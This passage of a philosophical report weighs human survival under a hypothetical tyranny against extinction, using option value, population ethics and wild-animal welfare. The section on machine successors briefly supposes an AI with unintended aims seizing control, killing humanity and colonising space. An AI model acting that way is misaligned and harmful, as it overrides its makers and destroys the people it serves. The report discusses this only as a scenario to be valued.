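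Traeger's definitions divide the 35 into two parts. If successors could stop but learned nothing about how their world would turn out, continuing would be worth −5 on average (30 from the chance of a good world, minus 35 from the chance of a bad one), so they would do better to stop. Survival would then be worth −10, the misery of the first period, which is 5 better than −15. Traeger calls this 5 the simple option value, the part that comes from being able to act later without new information. If successors do learn how their world has turned out, the value of survival rises from −10 to 20, and this further 30 is the quasi-option value, the part that comes from learning.

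The 20 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value. It is smaller than 35 because 15 of the 35 only makes up for a loss that choosing extinction now would avoid.

A large option value doesn't show that survival is better. If it takes four generations, not one, to find out how the tyranny will turn out, and each suffers a loss of 10, then b is 40. The option to stop is still worth 35 to a world that continues, but it only raises V from −45 to −10, so extinction is better. In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann accused another economist, Freeman, of a similar mistake. He had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative in their model, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be.

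They also agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to be added. It corrects an analysis that ignored later choices, so an analysis that already includes them doesn't need it. Someone who says that survival is worth 20 because successors can stop, and then adds more for "option value", has counted the same thing twice.

### The option to improve

So far, the model has not included any effort to improve the tyranny. Suppose survivors' efforts raise the chance of a good world from 0.3 to 0.45, and successors have no option to stop. V is then −10 + 45 − 27.5 = 7.5, so survival is better than extinction even without that option.

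The increase of 22.5 is ordinary expected value, not option value, because the calculation would be the same if the extra chance of a good world came from luck. Russell's example of Genghis and Kublai Khan also describes ordinary expected value. The chance of a ruler like Kublai belongs in p, and the figure of −15 already included a 30% chance that things would turn out well.

Option value in the strict sense requires someone who can choose after learning more, and the option to improve can have it too. Suppose the only way to raise the chance of a good world is an uprising, which would cause deaths and suffering worth −40. There is a 70% chance that the world does not improve by itself, and people decide whether to rise up once this is clear. In 15% of all cases, the rulers are divided and an uprising would succeed, turning a world worth −50 into one worth 100. In another 55%, the rulers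 are united and it would fail.

If people can't tell which kind of rulers they face, they have to rise in all of these cases or in none. Rising in all of them brings an average gain of 22.5 and an average loss of 28, so they do better not to rise, and V remains at −15. If they can tell, they rise only against divided rulers. The average loss falls to 6, which leaves a net gain of 16.5 and raises V to 1.5. Survival is then slightly better than extinction, even though the rulers are no weaker.

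Hook's point about police informers also applies here. A secret police force makes an uprising harder to win, and makes it dangerous for people to find out whether their rulers are divided or their neighbours would join in. A regime can therefore destroy much of the value of the option to improve by keeping its subjects ignorant, even if it could not defeat all of them together.

If improvement takes only the effort in the earlier example, which costs nothing extra, the two options combine as follows.

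| | Successors cannot stop | Successors can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good world is 0.3 | −15 | 20 |
| Efforts raise the chance to 0.45 | 7.5 | 35 |

The values of the two options can't be added together. Raising the chance of a good world is worth 22.5 if successors can't stop, but only 15 if they can, because failing to improve the world does less harm when they can stop. Likewise, the option to stop is worth less if the world is more likely to turn good. So if someone doubts that humanity would ever choose to stop, the option to improve matters more to the argument for survival.

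### What the model leaves out

The model treats extinction now as worth 0, which leaves out the deaths it would involve. Including them makes extinction worse, but it may also reduce the value of the option to stop. Suppose that ending humanity would cause 25 units of harm through suffering and early deaths, whenever it happened. Extinction now would then be worth −25, so survival would be better even with no later choice, since it would be worth −15. But successors who ended a bad world would cause the same harm, so the option to stop would add only 17.5 instead of 35. If the harm from ending humanity were greater than 50, they would do better to endure the bad world. A peaceful end through childlessness would avoid most of these deaths.

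People also disagree about G and L, and the calculation can't show whose judgement is right. Someone with a downside-focused view might value a good future at only 20. Survival would then be worth −4 even if successors could stop at once and without error, because the chance of a good future would not make up for the first period. Disagreement about L matters less if successors can stop, provided that they too think a bad world is worse than none. But people who have grown up under the tyranny may think their lives are worth living, and they would then continue. Someone today who values their world at −50 would have to go back to the original −15, because the successors would not use the option to stop.

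Finally, the model has only two possible outcomes, while many worlds would fall somewhere between them. If the 70% chance of a bad world were instead a 40% chance of a drab one worth −5 and a 30% chance of a terrible one worth −50, survival with no later choice would be worth 3 instead of −15, and the option to stop would add 17 instead of 35. Successors would also find it hardest to agree in the drab world, because small differences in how they judged their lives would put its value above or below zero.

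Successors could also have fewer children, rather than continuing as they were or dying out. Fewer people would then live under the regime, but some would remain who might one day change it. Fisher and Hanemann proved in 1989 that the prospect of learning makes early development less likely to be the best choice, but their proof covers only all-or-nothing decisions, so it can't be used to work out how far such a population should shrink. A second period that was still bad might not be the last, and people could keep waiting for generations for a recovery that always seemed possible. Whether they were right to wait would depend on the escape rate and on how much each generation suffered.

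## When a bad world is worse than no world

In the two-period model, life under the regime had negative value by assumption, but a world can be very bad without being worse than no world. If everyone alive today lost half of what makes their life good, it would be the greatest disaster in history, but most people might still be glad to be alive. When we call a world bad, we usually compare it with our own, or with what its people could have had, rather than with a world that has no people in it.

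Suppose the present generation of the 300 million will live out its years either way, and the question is whether another generation of the same size follows. This leaves the harm of killing out of the comparison. Let 0 be the welfare in a life on the border of being worth living, and 60 the welfare in a good life in a free country. The invented numbers below give the average good and bad in a lifetime for each group in the next generation.

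| Group | People | Good | Bad | Lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and their families | 30 million | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Ordinary subjects | 240 million | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Prisoners and other victims | 30 million | 20 | 40 | −20 |

Nine in ten of these people have lives worth living, but average welfare is only 6, a tenth of what it is in a free country.

### The same tyranny on different views

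On the total view, a world's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. The officials contribute 1,200, the ordinary subjects 1,200 and the victims −600, for a total of 1,800 (in millions, like all the totals below). An empty world contributes nothing, so another generation is better than none even if the regime never falls. This conflicts with the common thought that a regime with no hope of escape is worse than extinction. On the total view, that would be true only if the regime were a good deal crueller, with the victims' lives worse than −80. Only then would the argument for survival depend on a chance of escape.

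*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) points out that the total view explains simply why extinction would be so bad. On this view, every extra life worth living makes the world better, and by the same amount however many people already exist. The best-known objection is that the view implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The tyranny raises a similar problem. One free generation of 300 million people at 60 is worth 18,000, while eleven generations under the regime are worth 19,800. On the total view, it would be better for humanity to spend eleven generations under the regime than to have one free generation and then die out.

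Critical-level views avoid this by counting a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. Subtracting that level from each person's welfare and adding up the results gives the world's value. With a critical level of 10, the tyranny is worth −1,200, so an empty world is better. The same is true for any critical level above 6, the average welfare of the population. Some defenders also like that these views rank one long life above two short ones with the same total welfare.

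The drawback is that lives worth living can make the world worse. In this example, the 240 million ordinary subjects, who are glad to be alive, contribute −1,200 and the 30 million victims in prison −900, so the ordinary subjects lower the world's value more than the victims do. Mogensen adds that most animals, even those with pleasant lives, probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so the world would be better without nearly all of them.

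Someone might prefer to compare averages. Another generation at 6 would then improve the world only if the average for everyone who has ever lived is below 6. But in Parfit's case Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing and would make any new children suffer slightly less. Having those children would raise the average, but it is hard to see how it could make the world better.

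Person-affecting views hold that something can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people drawn to these views accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life doesn't make it better. This fits what most of us think about having children, which is that a couple do nothing wrong by not having a happy child but should not have a child who is certain to suffer terribly. If we count only the victims, the tyranny is worth −600 and an empty world is better. By the same reasoning, though, almost any future would be worse than extinction, since it would contain somebody with a miserable life.

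Mogensen replies that the asymmetry doesn't have this implication, and his reply also works for the tyranny. Suppose the same 300 million people instead lived in a drab world where every life is at 1. If adding lives worth living is never for the worse, the drab world is no worse than an empty one. Compared with the drab world, the tyranny makes each official better off by 39 and each ordinary subject better off by 4, but each victim worse off by 21. If those gains outweigh the losses, the tyranny is better than the drab world, so it can't be worse than an empty one either. The mistake was to assume that combining a bad thing with a neutral thing must produce something bad overall.

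I am less sure that this reply works here than in Mogensen's own example, where one person falls from 1 to −1 and another rises from 1 to 5. Under the tyranny, much of the gain goes to the people running the prisons. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that the tyranny isn't worse than extinction. Mogensen points out that if happy lives can neutralise the bad in a world, they can also neutralise the good, which makes it hard to show that survival would be better.

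David Benatar, a South African philosopher, goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. An official who would have had 60 units of good and 20 of bad is therefore spared the 20 by never existing, and loses nothing. Benatar concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". His argument is worth taking seriously because we seem to think this way about people who never exist. We don't pity them for the pleasures they miss, but we can be glad that a child who would have lived in agony was never conceived.

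Mogensen finds the same mistaken addition in Benatar's argument. Benatar accepts that a life with mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has two periods, each worth 1, and compare it with a life worth 5 in one period and −1 in the other. Most people would prefer the second life, since the extra pleasure more than makes up for the pain. But if the second life is better than the first, and the first is no worse than never existing, then the second is no worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever better for someone to accept pain now for greater happiness later.

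People with downside-focused views can accept that happiness has value, as long as they give suffering much more weight. Vinding (2020) gives a good reason for this weighting in *Suffering and happiness*. Giving a joy-inducing drug to someone who is already untroubled seems much less important than giving an anaesthetic to someone in surgery, even if the drug has no drawbacks.

How much extra weight we must give to suffering before the tyranny is worse than an empty world depends on whether we weigh whole lives or the good and bad within them. If we weigh whole lives, the victims' misery has to count more than four times as much as other people's welfare. If we weigh the good and bad within each life, there are 13,200 units of good and 11,400 of bad, so the bad only has to count about 1.16 times as much. Someone with quite mild downside-focused views could therefore think the tyranny worse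 than an empty world, because even the ordinary subjects' lives contain almost as much bad as good.

Some views hold that happiness can never make up for suffering, or can do so only in certain cases. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes the view that pleasure can make up for suffering only within the same person's life. An ordinary subject's good years could then make up for her own bad ones, but not for a prisoner's suffering. The strictest negative utilitarians care only about minimising suffering, so they would value the tyranny at −11,400.

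The usual objection to negative utilitarianism, from the philosopher R. N. Smart, is that its followers should welcome a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen notes that this overlooks other animals, which would go on suffering unless the weapon killed them too. But the objection still has force if the weapon could end all sentient life, because a negative utilitarian should then welcome its use in wonderful worlds as well as terrible ones. On this view, even a free generation whose members each had 70 units of good and 10 of bad would count as −3,000.

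### Agonies that no good could outweigh

A more limited view is that ordinary pains and pleasures can be balanced against each other, but some agonies are too bad for any amount of good to outweigh. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks whether someone should deflect an asteroid that would otherwise end all life on Earth. He uses a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who thought we should judge an outcome by imagining going through all of its experiences ourselves. Crisp would not be eager to accept an offer from God to live through every pain and pleasure still to come if life continues.

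Someone who cares about the separateness of people could reject that test, because it treats everyone's experiences as if they belonged to one person. Crisp's main argument doesn't depend on it. He considers an hour of torture by electric shock, which one victim described as like having every bone of every joint broken at the same time. The victim also feels terror, humiliation and despair. Crisp thinks it is not unreasonable to hold that no amount of pleasure, knowledge, friendship or beauty could counterbalance such an hour. If so, a future that contains even one such hour is worse than extinction, however good the rest of it is, and the tyranny would almost certainly contain many.

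Crisp does not claim that this is true. *Would extinction be so bad?* concludes only that the question deserves more attention. A longer academic version, *Pessimism about the Future*, argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism. It also allows that some experience may be so good that it outweighs any amount of bad, and that optimism based on this would be no less reasonable than pessimism, though Crisp is inclined to find it less plausible.

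The most serious objection to his view is about where to draw the line. A series of hours could start with the pain of a hangnail and end with torture, each hour slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series there must be an hour that a large enough amount of good could outweigh, followed by one that no amount could, and the only difference between them might be a slightly higher voltage. Crisp compares this to baldness. We can be sure that one man is bald and another is not without knowing how many hairs separate them, and we can be just as sure that torture is agonising and a hangnail is not. I think this explains why we needn't know where the line is, but not why so much should depend on it, since little depends on whether a man with slightly thinner hair counts as bald.

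Another objection is that if the hour were split into 3,600 separate seconds spread over a very long and happy life, it would seem absurd to choose immediate death to avoid an occasional second of pain. Crisp replies that the objector may be concentrating on how little each second matters and overlooking how bad they are together. He adds that much of the horror of torture lies in dreading the next few minutes, which scattered seconds would not involve. The second reply seems better to me, but it implies that the hour of torture is worse than the sum of its moments of physical pain, so the scattered seconds are no longer evidence for or against his view.

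These cases are also hard to judge. Most of us have never been tortured, and people who have been often say they can't convey what it was like. Crisp quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who found that once her severe pain from a tumour stopped, even she could remember only that it had happened, not what it felt like. This is a reason to distrust a comfortable person's confidence that the pain was worth it. But someone in agony may be equally unable to appreciate the goods being weighed against the pain, so the difficulty supports agnosticism at least as well as pessimism.

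Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar conclusion from two beliefs that many people share:

- Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Enough lives that are only just not worth living would outweigh any number of good lives.

The second belief implies that any number of good lives can be outweighed by some number of barely bad ones. The first implies that the tortured lives are worse than that number of barely bad lives. So the tortured lives outweigh any number of good lives.

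If we also assume that we can always compare two populations, and that people who are the same in both don't affect the comparison, then the first belief implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a thousand barely bad ones. Then two would be no worse than two thousand, and so on. No number of tortured lives would be worse than every number of barely bad ones, which contradicts the first belief.

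Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion. We could avoid it by giving up the first belief, which is false on the total view when each life's value is a single number. A large enough population of barely bad lives would then be worse than ten billion tortured ones. We could instead hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives could outweigh them. Both options are hard to believe, though perhaps not as hard as the idea that one tortured life would make it better for a flourishing civilisation never to exist.

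If we give up only the assumption that populations are always comparable, enough tortured lives still outweigh any amount of good, but the number needed may be very large. Mogensen considers ten billion. With 30 million victims in each generation, the tyranny would take 334 generations to reach that number, even if every victim's life were bad enough to count. We could then hold that a shorter tyranny is better than no world and still accept that no good can compensate for some amount of torture.

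In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. The story seems to support the pessimists, but Mogensen thinks most readers sympathise with those citizens because the city wrongs the child and they don't want to be complicit, rather than because they think the city is worse than nothing. He would react differently if the child lived in a distant country and the city had not caused her suffering. We should therefore be careful about judging the tyranny by our disgust at officials who live well off their prisoners, since that disgust may reflect the officials' guilt more than whether the world is better than an empty one.

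### Estimates of today's balance

If we knew whether the present world had positive or negative value overall, we would have some idea of how much worse a world could get before it was worse than nothing. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) try to estimate this on something close to the total view, including animals as well as people. They then ask what would happen if a civilisation like ours spread to other planets and took animals with it.

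They think human welfare is probably positive. In nearly every country, more than half of people say that they are very happy or rather happy, and when researchers contacted Americans during the day to ask how they felt, the average answer was 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. But people may avoid suicide because of their families or a fear of hell, and they may overstate their happiness in surveys. The suffering of the worst off could also be intense enough to outweigh everyone else's happiness. This evidence would be even weaker under a tyranny, where people might not dare to tell a researcher that they were unhappy.

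Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average welfare of farmed animals is probably negative. There are three or four farmed land animals for every human, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. Experts disagree about some species. Norwood and Lusk's book *Compassion by the Pound* gives caged hens and pigs negative scores but chickens raised for meat a positive one, which many people find hard to believe.

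Wild animals are the most uncertain group, and by far the largest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use estimates of 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Many species have huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, often painfully. If those short lives are on balance bad, wild animal welfare as a whole could easily be negative. But very young fish and insects may be barely conscious, so their lives might be only slightly bad, or might not count at all.

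To add all this up, one has to decide how much an insect's welfare counts compared with a person's. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, total welfare is positive in a future where humans settle space, because happy people dominate the total. Weighting by the square root of that number makes the total negative, because suffering wild animals then dominate it.

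For example, suppose that a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect, and that there are 100,000 insects for every person in the future. If we weight by neuron count, those insects together have a tenth of the person's weight. If we weight by the square root of neuron count, a thousand insects equal one person, so the 100,000 have 100 times the person's weight. If welfare per unit of weight is 1 for people and −1 for insects, the total for each person is 0.9 with neuron count and −99 with the square root. The sign changes because the square root shrinks the gap between large and small brains, and there are so many insects.

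The number of insects matters just as much. At today's ratio of at least 100 million insects per person, insects would outweigh people in this example even when weighted by neuron count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of animals to humans to fall, but they list this among several low-confidence assumptions that could reverse the result again. Others include how well human and insect lives go and whether people will eventually improve the lives of wild animals. Since nobody knows how an animal's capacity to suffer depends on its neurons, I don't think we can use the model to determine whether the future's value is above zero, but it does show that small changes in our assumptions can reverse the answer.

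In the tyranny, which stays on Earth, farmed animals are easier to account for than wild ones because human extinction would close the farms but leave most wild animals alive. If the farms that feed the 300 million people lowered the total by 2,000, the next generation would be worth −200 instead of 1,800 on the total view. Human extinction could then be better even though nine in ten people would have lives worth living.

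### Which views still need a chance of recovery

We now return to the two-period model to ask how likely recovery would have to be on each view. Suppose the next generation lives under the tyranny, and the one after it lives either under the same tyranny or in the free world where everyone has 70 units of good and 10 of bad. Nobody has the option to stop, and we again leave out the farms.

| What counts | A generation under tyranny | A free generation | Chance of recovery needed |
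|---|---|---|---|
| All welfare equally (total view) | 1,800 | 18,000 | None |
| Welfare above or below a critical level of 10 | −1,200 | 15,000 | 15% |
| All welfare, with the bad counting double | −9,600 | 15,000 | 78% |
| Only lives not worth living | −600 | 0 | No chance is enough |
| Only the bad in each life | −11,400 | −3,000 | No chance is enough |

If the world that follows lasts for many generations instead of one, the 15% falls to about 7% and the 78% to about 39%, because the first generation's suffering matters less by comparison. The option to improve makes the most difference in these cases, because on the total view survival is already better without it, and on the last two views even certain recovery would not be enough.

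The fourth row uses the simple reading of the procreation asymmetry, without Mogensen's reply. With his reply, survival is no longer worse than extinction, but a good future doesn't clearly make survival better. If humanity continues, a person-affecting view can still support overthrowing the regime for the sake of people who will live either way. People already alive might also want to survive because they hope to see the regime fall. But the chance of recovery matters to that hope only if recovery might come within their lifetimes, and the hope doesn't give them a reason to have children.

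Crisp's hour of torture has much the same effect as the last two rows. On that view, the good in a free world still counts, but it can't make up for what happens in the regime's prisons before recovery. For someone who thinks no happy future can offset suffering, G in the two-period model is effectively zero. The option to stop doesn't save the argument. It would prevent further suffering if the world stayed bad, but extinction now would prevent that suffering and the misery of the first period too. The philosopher Simon Knutsson quotes a Swedish passage that expresses this attitude: it makes no great difference whether 10 or 100 perfectly happy generations come after us, but it matters a good deal whether 10 or 100 unhappy ones do.

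Such a person could still prefer survival if people would go on to prevent suffering that would otherwise happen. Commenting on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, one reader suggests that our descendants might carry out "cosmic rescue missions" to end suffering elsewhere in the universe. Another replies that our descendants may be too cruel or indifferent to bother, or may never have the technology.

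Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate whether survival would prevent more suffering than it creates, using what they call wild guesses. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings we would care about, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving suffering, which averages out to about 5% of altruistic resources. They also assume that people will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to cruel ones, so the resources spent on causing suffering would equal about 2.5% of altruistic resources. Survival would then prevent twice as much suffering as it created. They call this an upper bound, since altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

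The result depends heavily on how kind the people in charge are. On the same assumptions, survival stops reducing suffering once cruel aims take up about 5% of these resources instead of 2.5%. A regime that imprisons and torments a tenth of its people could easily exceed 5%. Someone who cares only about suffering therefore has little reason to want this tyranny to continue unless its successors are likely to be much kinder and able to help others.

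## What extinction ends and what might remain or return

If humans went extinct, most other animals would probably still be alive, and in time another species might build a civilisation. So far, this report has valued an Earth without people at 0, as though nothing that mattered could happen there again. The second premise of the argument for survival makes a similar assumption, that extinction permanently removes the chance of improvement.

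Calling extinction irreversible could mean that no good civilisation will ever arise again, or only that nobody can choose to undo the loss. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* defends only the second claim. Before dying out, people could make a good later civilisation more likely, perhaps by leaving records for it, but once they were gone they could not respond to anything new.

Human extinction ends humanity's option value in the strict sense, even if intelligent apes take over ten million years later. That isn't enough to support Russell's version of the argument, which relies on luck, such as a better ruler coming to power. Luck could also produce something good on an Earth without people. To defend his ranking, Russell would have to say that a bad human world is more likely to turn good than a world without people is to produce something good, or that it matters whether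 the people who benefit are human.

### Another intelligent species on Earth

There is probably enough time for non-human successors to evolve. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimate that the brightening Sun will make complex life impossible in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. A more cautious commenter on the forum post *Not all x-risk is the same* gives about 500 million years and doubts that this is long enough, but it is more than seven times as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out.

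Whether evolution would produce intelligence again is much less certain. The main argument that it wouldn't comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that people had appeared fairly late in the Earth's habitable life. The ageing of the Sun and the evolution of animals are different processes, so they have no obvious reason to take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. But if it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will appear on only a few planets, by luck, and usually late even there. Only those planets have observers, so our late appearance is what we should expect if intelligence is very rare.

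Carter explained this rarity by "hard steps", evolutionary changes that intelligence requires and that would usually take longer than the time available. If there are n hard steps, intelligence should appear when about 1/(n + 1) of the habitable time is left. The Earth has a little under a fifth left, which fits four or five steps. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) considers a higher range.

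Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the idea to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assume that each has a constant chance of happening per year, but make almost no initial assumption about the size of that chance. They then correct for the fact that we could only be here to study the dates if all four had happened in time. They estimate that the typical waiting times are longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Even if the average waits were infinitely long, the probability of observing these dates would stay above zero, so the dates cannot rule out extremely unlikely transitions.

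Unless the disaster killed almost everything, though, complex cells, sex and animals with brains would still exist after human extinction, and evolution would have to repeat only the last step. Assuming again a constant chance per year, and a billion years left, the probability of repeating it is 63% if the average wait is a billion years, about 10% if ten billion, and 1% if a hundred billion.

Some biologists think the last step is very hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Ernst Mayr's observation that only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth evolved this kind of intelligence. They add that human language may have depended on a rare combination of genetic changes, none of them useful alone.

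Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there may be no hard steps. They point out that crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. In their view, humans may be the only species with advanced technology because they took over the niche and drove similar species, possibly including the Neanderthals, to extinction. If so, human extinction would remove the main obstacle to another species developing advanced technology.

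Mills and colleagues give another explanation for why humans arrived so late. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. A new species would not have to wait for oxygen. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and the evidence does not seem strong enough to choose between a 1% and a 50% chance of a second civilisation.

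How humans die out also affects whether something like us could return. A disease that killed only people would leave chimpanzees, which shared an ancestor with us only several million years ago. An asteroid that killed every large land animal would leave evolution much further to go. Big Think, introducing an interview with Toby Ord about extinction, describes a bird on the island of Aldabra that evolved a second time in nearly the same form. This example is little evidence about whether something like us would return, because the second bird came from the same lineage as the first, and the human lineage would be gone.

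A new species might be kinder or crueller than we are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should expect to like its values less than those of our own descendants. What we would value after long reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, which our descendants are more likely to share. Several readers of their draft disagreed because they did not expect their own considered values to depend on being human. Someone who cares only about happiness and suffering might have no reason to prefer a human civilisation to an equally happy one descended from chimpanzees. Greaves similarly says that, from an impartial perspective, a takeover by another intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe.

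### Civilisations from other planets

A civilisation elsewhere would have to pass every hard step from the beginning. If the origin of life is very improbable but the step from apes to people is not, intelligence might be likely to return to Earth and still be extremely rare in the universe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that published estimates of how often life-bearing planets produce complex or intelligent life differ by up to 100 orders of magnitude. Other researchers had calculated that we are not alone in the observable universe if the odds of intelligence evolving on a habitable planet are better than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think there is a substantial probability that the odds are worse. If Mills and colleagues are right that intelligence can evolve without hard steps (extremely unlikely evolutionary transitions), civilisations should be common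 on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

Nobody has found an alien civilization so far. Mills and colleagues note that this doesn't puzzle most people who search for signals, because they have examined so little of the sky. The absence of visitors may be more informative. A slow ship could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, so a species determined to spread has had plenty of time to reach us.

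Extraterrestrials would also exist whether or not humans did, so most of the good and bad in their lives would be the same either way. Our extinction changes this only if they then use places that humans would have used. That might be a great deal of space if humans would have spread through the galaxy, but it is only one planet in the case of the 300 million, who have never left Earth.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect extraterrestrials to care mostly about things that seem neither good nor bad to us. If so, a takeover by them might have close to zero value, though they could still cause a lot of suffering through indifference.

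### Machines that outlast their makers

Machines differ from the other possible successors because they might already exist when humans died out, and might have killed them. The chance of a machine successor therefore depends heavily on the cause of extinction. It would have been practically nil after a nuclear war in 1962, but would be high if an artificial intelligence with aims its makers never intended took control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a system would probably colonise space.

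They expect nearly all moral views to prefer a future shaped by human values. The machines might create huge numbers of conscious digital minds to do useful work and not care whether those minds suffered, but any suffering would be a side effect of pursuing other aims. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that a machine devoted to making paperclips has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paperclips. If neither the machines nor anything they made were conscious, their civilisation would have no value on any view that counts only welfare.

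People could also build successors on purpose. Andrea Lavazza suggests humanoid robots that learn our main characteristics by imitation and so hand down what is valuable about us. An algorithm, he proposes, might select which characteristics to keep. Under the tyranny of the 300 million, the government would probably choose them, and its robots might preserve the regime's values after everyone it had oppressed was dead.

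An article in Salon (2023) uses the term "normative extinction" for cases in which our successors lack something they ought to have. People disagree about what successors ought to have, so some may see a world of machines as humanity's continuation and others as no better than an empty planet.

### What a replacement does to the calculation

If r is the probability that another civilisation replaces humanity and X is its expected value, extinction is worth rX instead of 0. In the two-period model, a good human world is worth 100 and the tyranny has a 30% chance of becoming one. Suppose that r is 0.25 and that human survival would prevent any replacement. If the replacement would be as good as a good human world, X is 100 and extinction is worth 25. If X is −100, extinction is worth −25.

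| | No replacement | Good replacement | Bad replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| Survival, successors cannot stop | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| The same, but efforts raise the chance of a good world to 0.45 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Survival, successors can stop | 20 | 37.5 | 2.5 |

The good replacement reverses the result in the third row. Survival at 7.5 was better than an empty Earth, but it is worse than a one-in-four chance of a flourishing new civilisation. The bad replacement reverses the result in the second row, since miserable survival at −15 was worse than an empty Earth but is better than −25.

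In the last row, survival is better in every column. If successors can stop, they can still leave the Earth to whatever might follow, so waiting a generation barely reduces the chance of a good replacement.

This is also true of tyrannies that end by themselves. A regime that lasted ten thousand years before everyone died would use up a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of years available, so a new species would have about the same chance afterwards as if humans died out now. The 25 or −25 would then appear on both sides and cancel out. A replacement therefore affects the comparison mainly if humans would otherwise last for a very long time, spread into space, or leave the Earth less able to produce another civilisation, for example by wiping out the other apes.

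Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the possibility of something non-human replacing humanity should matter more to pessimists about humanity than to optimists. They assume that a non-human future would have a worse ratio of good to bad than a human one. A pessimist who expects 40 units of good for every 60 of bad from humans must then expect the replacement to be bad on balance too, which makes extinction less attractive. For an optimist who expects 60 of good for every 40 of bad, the effect depends on how much worse the ratio gets. If it falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the replacement is still good on balance and weakens the case for survival, but if it falls to 0.75, the replacement is bad and strengthens that case.

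The pessimist may still prefer extinction. If a human future is worth −20 and a replacement has a 10% chance of arising, survival is better only if the replacement would be worse than −200.

Their assumption is also doubtful when the survivors live under a tyranny. It may be reasonable to expect the average human civilisation to suit us better than the average alternative, but the 300 million already live in one that has gone badly wrong. A new species might do better simply because it would start without that government.

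### Wild animals after people

A world without people would still contain enormous numbers of wild animals. Their welfare matters to the comparison between human survival and extinction only because people change how many of them there are and how they live.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that humans have so far affected wild animals mainly by reducing their numbers through habitat destruction. If humans went extinct, forests would grow back and fill with more animals. This would make things worse if most of those animals have lives that are bad on balance, and better if their lives are mostly good. It is hard to say which is right, because the previous section's doubts about weighing insects against people apply here too.

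Humans might also learn to help wild animals. They already vaccinate some against rabies, and a richer and more knowledgeable society could do much more against disease and starvation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelties of nature. On his view, someone who cares only about suffering should hesitate to welcome human extinction, because it would leave hundreds of millions of years of predation, parasites and hunger with nobody able to intervene. A later intelligent species might intervene, but only if one evolved and cared enough.

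The conclusion reverses if people would spread wild animals to other planets, perhaps to make those planets habitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wild animals on Earth will suffer a net total of 100 units before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A 4% chance that humans eventually prevent half of this suffering reduces expected suffering by 2 units. A 1% chance that they create five more planets, each with as much suffering as Earth, increases it by 5 units. Survival would therefore increase expected suffering, even though people were four times as likely to reduce it as to spread it.

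Humans can remove at most the suffering that exists, but they could keep adding to it for as long as they found new planets. They could remove more if, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest, there is suffering elsewhere in the universe that future people could relieve. By the time they wrote, Brian Tomasik, another writer who prioritizes reducing suffering, had stopped supporting efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than artificial intelligence.

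All these effects are probably smaller for the 300 million. They occupy much less land than today's eight billion people, so wildlife would already have recovered in many places. A poor country under police rule is also unlikely to settle other planets or spend much on sick animals. Their survival would help wild animals a great deal only if a kinder society replaced the regime, but that society would also be the most able to carry animals into space.

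## How likely a bad world is to recover

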